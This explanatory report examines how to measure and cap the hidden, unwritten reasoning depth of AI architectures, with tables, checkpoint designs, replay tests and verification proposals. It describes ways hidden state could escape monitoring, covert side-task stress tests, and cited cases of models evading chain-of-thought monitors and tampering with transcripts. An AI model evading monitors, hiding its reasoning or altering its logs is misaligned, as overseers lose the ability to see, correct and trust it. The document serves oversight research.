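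The second condition matters because a company that has already paid for a large training run has a strong reason to accept the result. To compute the limit in advance, an assessor needs the maximum number of loops and latent steps, the cache layout, a list of everything that persists after a run, and the longest context. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* suggests that assessors could also evaluate every model at a context of one million tokens, whatever its actual maximum. This would hardly change the figure for a standard transformer but would greatly increase it for a design whose depth grows with every token.

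The third condition is necessary because operators can change the serving configuration without retraining the model. For example, they can double a loop count or use LatentMAS to add hidden hand-overs through a standard interface. An inspector can check the counters for loops and latent steps, and what the software loads when a run starts.

A replay test could catch hidden state that the counters miss. The serving software records the next-token probabilities as the model writes. The inspector later picks some requests at random, feeds their complete text through a copy of the model that can't exceed the declared depth, and compares the probabilities. For a standard transformer or a linear recurrent hybrid, the two sets of probabilities should match apart from rounding. A larger difference would mean something other than the text had influenced the original run. A match is weaker evidence,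 because the sample can miss rare cases.

### The designs side by side

In this table, *P* is the depth of one ordinary forward pass.

| Design | Longest hidden path | What caps it | What breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *P* | Number of layers | A route from late layers to early ones |
| Hybrid with linear recurrent layers | *P* plus a scan in each recurrent layer | Number of layers and, weakly, context length | A nonlinear step in the recurrence |
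| Nonlinear recurrence | *P* plus several gates for every token | Context length | Carrying the state into another run |
| Looped, separate cache for each loop | At most *k* × *P* for *k* loops | Maximum loop count | Raising the count, or starting each token from the previous token's final state |
| Looped, early loops read late entries | Up to *k* − 1 more loops for every token | Number of tokens written | Saving the cache for another run |
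| Latent steps between stretches of text | (*n* + 1) × *P* for *n* steps | Maximum number of steps in the whole answer | Counting each stretch separately |
| Hidden vector beside every token | *P* for every token | Output length | Carrying the vector into another run |
| Vector memory, rewritten once per run | *P* for every run | Number of runs before a reset | Never resetting, or rewriting more often |
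| Hidden hand-overs between agents | Up to the sum of the agents' hidden paths | Number of agents in the chain | Agents that pass state in a circle or start new agents |

Standard transformers, linear hybrids and looped models with separate caches can work under a low cap on unwritten reasoning without stopping early, because they can continue a task of any length by writing more text. With nonlinear recurrence, a shared cache that early loops can read, or a vector beside every token, the depth of unwritten reasoning grows as the model writes, so a low cap means short answers or frequent resets. Vector memory has the same problem across runs. With latent steps, the cap depends on how many the operator allows, which could be six or 6,000.

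Real systems combine these features, so the assessor has to trace the combined path. If a model runs four loops per pass and takes ten latent steps, its hidden path can be 44 times as long as one run through its layers. An assessor who looked up the two features separately would find only factors of 4 and 11.

### Where to put the number

Redwood asks companies to measure and report depth but doesn't set a limit. One possible limit is 34,000 gates, since Redwood would be surprised to find any current model that reasons in text above that level. This is twice Redwood's upper bound for open models, so at the growth rate Redwood projects, those models would take at least three years to reach it.

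The exact cap hardly matters for designs that feed back a vector at every token. The small full-bandwidth transformer, at about 1,800 gates per pass, would exceed 34,000 after 19 tokens. The exact cap matters much more for looped models. By Redwood's approximate formula, the earlier example with 60 layers has a depth of 5,160 for one loop, 30,960 for six and 36,120 for seven. A cap of 34,000 would allow six loops, so someone who considers two loops acceptable and six dangerous needs a lower cap.

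A cap measured in gates would also let a small model chain more hidden passes than a large one. Gemma 3 1B could chain 17 and stay under 34,000 gates. That seems acceptable if the aim is to limit hidden sequential work, since a large transformer can already do as much in one pass. But a developer who wants to avoid hidden vectors altogether needs a separate rule against routes from late layers to early ones.

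Redwood recommends exempting systems that aren't general-purpose from the limit, such as standalone image generators and tools for interpreting a model's activations.

### When a text checkpoint bounds an agent

Some agents may use latent steps to save tokens. A developer could still limit such an agent's depth by making it write down its state at regular intervals. Whether this works depends on what the software keeps each time.

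Suppose an agent works in 100 segments, and in each segment the model makes eight forward passes. The first pass starts from text, and each later pass starts from the final vector of the previous one. The eighth pass begins a text summary, which the model then finishes as usual. Each pass has a depth of 1,954, which is Redwood's count for Gemma 3 1B.

Within a segment, the longest hidden path runs through all eight passes:

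8 × 1,954 = 15,632

Writing the rest of the summary doesn't lengthen the chain of unwritten reasoning. The computation for each new token starts from text at the first layer, and anything it reads from the cache enters at the layer it came from.

If the next segment receives only text, all information reaching it passes through readable tokens. The count therefore restarts with each segment, and the agent's depth stays at about 15,600 no matter how many segments it completes.

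If the software keeps the KV cache, the first pass of each new segment can read entries from the eighth pass of the previous one. In the second segment, the top layer of that first pass is therefore eight passes deep, and the seven feedback steps that follow add seven more. After 100 segments, the path is 7 × 100 + 1 = 701 passes long. If the software also feeds the last hidden vector into the next segment, each segment adds all eight passes.

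| What survives the checkpoint | Longest hidden path after 100 segments | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 8 passes | 15,632 |
| Text and the KV cache | 701 passes | 1.37 million |
| Text, the KV cache and the last hidden vector | 800 passes | 1.56 million |

In all three cases, the log could show the same 100 summaries.

The software has to delete the cache entries for the summary as well as those for the latent steps, then recompute the summary's entries from its words alone. The model attended to the latent steps at every layer while writing the summary, so the summary's original entries contain results of the latent work. The simplest way to be sure none of it remains is to run each segment in a new process that receives only text.

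The checkpoint has to apply during training as well. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* warns that text can stop counting as readable if gradients flow from later computation back into the activations that produced it, even when they don't pass through the sampled token itself. The summaries might therefore no longer count as readable if a developer trains the agent with hidden vectors connecting the segments and cuts the connection only in deployment. Making the same cut during training prevents gradients from flowing back from one segment to the one before.

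If one pass has depth *d* and the cap is *D*, the software can allow at most *D*/*d* passes, rounded down, between checkpoints. With a cap of 17,000, Gemma 3 1B can run eight passes. A model with a depth of 10,000 per pass can run only one, so it can't take latent steps.

### What the checkpoint costs

Rebuilding the cache takes less computation than it might seem. Suppose the prompt has 10,000 tokens and each segment adds 500 tokens of text. Without checkpoints, the model processes 60,000 tokens over 100 segments, not counting latent steps. Rereading all the text so far at each checkpoint would add about 3.5 million tokens.

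But the model only has to reread the text written since the last checkpoint. Cache entries don't depend on later tokens, so those already rebuilt from text stay valid. Rereading 500 tokens at each of 99 checkpoints adds 49,500 tokens, or about 83%. Rereading them takes much less time than writing them did, because the model can process them in parallel. If the summary replaces the older text, the software has to process the shortened context again, as it already does for coding agents that compact their context this way.

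The loss in accuracy is harder to predict, because the agent loses everything it worked out but didn't write down. REMORY's agents scored 3 to 10 points lower without their memory vectors, but the software had also removed the older text, which a checkpoint can keep in full. The full-bandwidth transformer would probably lose little, since three parallel passes over its text rebuilt nearly all its hidden state.

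An agent trained with checkpoints would have a reason to write down what it needs. This could make its summaries more informative, but could also teach it to encode information in them that people can't read. A developer would have to measure both effects before relying on checkpoints.

### Who would verify the figure

Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026), Redwood Research asks companies to let outsiders check how they consider these effects.

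The reports would cover all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes because companies can more easily abandon an architecture early in its development. For these models, a company would publish the greatest depth in any real use and the depth of the models it uses most.

An outside verifier might not see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough if staff also had a way to report false statements to the verifier. The company could protect its secrets further by reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's. By Redwood's approximate formula, the 60-layer model with two loops has a depth of 10,320 and Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,976, so the company would report 5.2. Competitors couldn't tell from that number whether the model had 60 layers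 run twice, 120 separate layers or some other combination. The company would also have to publish its method, with any necessary redactions.

But the multiple also doesn't show how easily an operator could raise the depth. In the looped model, this only requires changing a setting. Companies should therefore also report the greatest depth at which a model still works well, a figure that *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* mentions as potentially informative.

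Interviews seem adequate for establishing how a company designed and trained a model, but they are a weak check on the running system, because a setting can change the day after an interview and few employees may notice. To check the running system, a verifier needs access to the serving software or regular replay tests.

Depth also doesn't capture all hidden communication. Redwood Research notes that agents could exchange parts of their caches in concerning ways while increasing depth only slightly. It asks companies to state separately whether agents communicate through hidden vectors, share vector memories or receive one another's cache entries.

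### Evidence beyond depth

Redwood also proposes comparing a model's general ability with its ability when it can't write out its reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, could measure both. If a new architecture raised the second score much more than its historical relationship with the first would predict, the architecture might be making hidden reasoning disproportionately easier. This comparison would detect improvements that leave depth unchanged, but it requires a trained model and careful fine-tuning to bring out what the model can do.

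Stress tests would show whether a model can use its hidden reasoning to evade a monitor. Testers give the model an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, such as those in Linux Arena, a set of simulated work environments. They then measure how often it completes the side task without being caught by a monitor that reads its chain of thought. They start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to act covertly. Some fine-tuning is necessary because the model might otherwise hide how well it can evade the monitor.

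Testers could also study misbehaviour that occurs in real use. Redwood suggests looking for the largest steps of reasoning that the model didn't write down. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. They would repeat this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method produced a capable model with much greater depth.

Each company would also publish its policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence it would accept that one is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants each company to disclose how much research it devotes to such architectures, for example as a share of research computing and a number of researchers. That could warn outsiders before the first such model appears.

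Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had already given broader advice in May, in *Loss of Oversight* (2026). Based on interviews with 25 experts, their report for the UK AI Security Institute finds that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. According to Taylor's summary, developers should keep reasoning and memory in text "where possible" and store enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. They should also forecast whether the properties behind their safety arguments will last, so that those arguments "do not silently expire".

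UK AISI's advice favours the same designs as a depth limit but lets each developer decide what is possible. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the institute, warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties. Requiring developers to report depth would address this for architecture.

### What has happened since

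OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better text prediction by the base model. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Pachocki, one of the study's senior authors, had said in September that the expected decline in monitoring didn't depend on changes in architecture. The study gives a reason to track architecture, but it doesn't contradict him, because it finds other causes as well.

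On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the assessors can access model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff when an evaluation needs it. With source code for the model and its serving software, an assessor could compute depth directly and check which loops read which cache entries.

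In the announced work, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months working on four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim depends partly on hidden depth, but none of the four sets a limit on that depth.

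Interviews are also a weak way to verify claims under these terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. An inspector checking a model's depth under similar terms would do better to rely on code and logs than on interviews.

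Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government.

In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a separate case for keeping reasoning readable, arguing that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They begin with the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. A limit on hidden reasoning would therefore help people prevent incidents and establish who was responsible for them.

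### Efficiency and competition

Developers have commercial reasons to reject a limit. Kahn reports that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but doesn't name the studies. Repeating a layer takes as much computation as adding one, so looped models could save that much only by making better use of each operation. Kahn also notes that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* (2026), argues that OpenAI has started an arms race in which companies gain an advantage by making their models less transparent.

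Readable reasoning can require more computation even without a new architecture. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but the extra computation would be significant for a company that serves millions of requests.

The benefits lost to a depth limit depend on the design. A looped model can stay under a limit of 34,000 and still save memory, including cache memory if the developer chooses a safe layout. Vector memory and per-token feedback would lose most of their benefits under a limit, unless developers found ways to achieve the same gains through text.

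One company's restraint might also achieve little if its competitors don't follow. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to help create an industry standard. Kokotajlo said this would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Such a specification could include a maximum depth and a published method for counting it. Experts interviewed for the UK institute's report disagree about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. If latent reasoning turns out to be much cheaper, a voluntary standard will be hard to maintain.

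### A cap that someone can raise later

A company could promise two loops today and run eight next year. Redwood's proposal would make any change to the company's published policy public, but wouldn't forbid it.

A developer can make a cap harder to raise by training the model with it. A model trained for exactly two loops may gain little from more, much as Ouro hardly improved beyond its usual four, though fine-tuning might change this. The cap is hardest to raise when the model uses separate layers instead of repeating the same ones.

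Commitments should therefore specify which changes trigger a new review. A higher loop count, a different cache layout and a new route for hidden vectors between runs would all trigger one, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

### Fragile and dishonest text

A depth limit can hold while the written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring. Developers can train a model to compress several written steps into one forward pass, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* confirms that this leaves the model's depth unchanged. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It measures models' ability without written reasoning and their control over the reasoning text, but calls both measures imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning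 were no better at evading monitors.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites experiments in which models learned to evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. Redwood reports that models involved in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their transcripts. A monitor can therefore miss the reasoning that matters even when the text it reads is legible.

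Redwood replies that these pressures do much more damage when a model can do long reasoning without text. A model with high depth can leave its reasoning out of the text, whereas one with low depth has to find a way to hide it in words. This seems right for tasks that need long sequential work, and it is a reason to have a limit even though the text is fragile.

Schulz describes a safety argument that can hold even if the chain of thought includes irrelevant or invented steps. Evaluators first show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought. They then show that a monitor would catch the model if it used the chain of thought to reason about causing one.

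A depth limit supports the first part by restricting how much sequential work the model can do unseen, but it isn't enough by itself, because evaluators still have to test what the model can do within the limit. For the second part, Schulz argues that if any prompt lets a widely deployed model evade its monitor, evaluators should assume the model can do so in deployment. Dangerous acts that take so little reasoning that none of it appears in the text need separate safeguards, whatever the model's depth.
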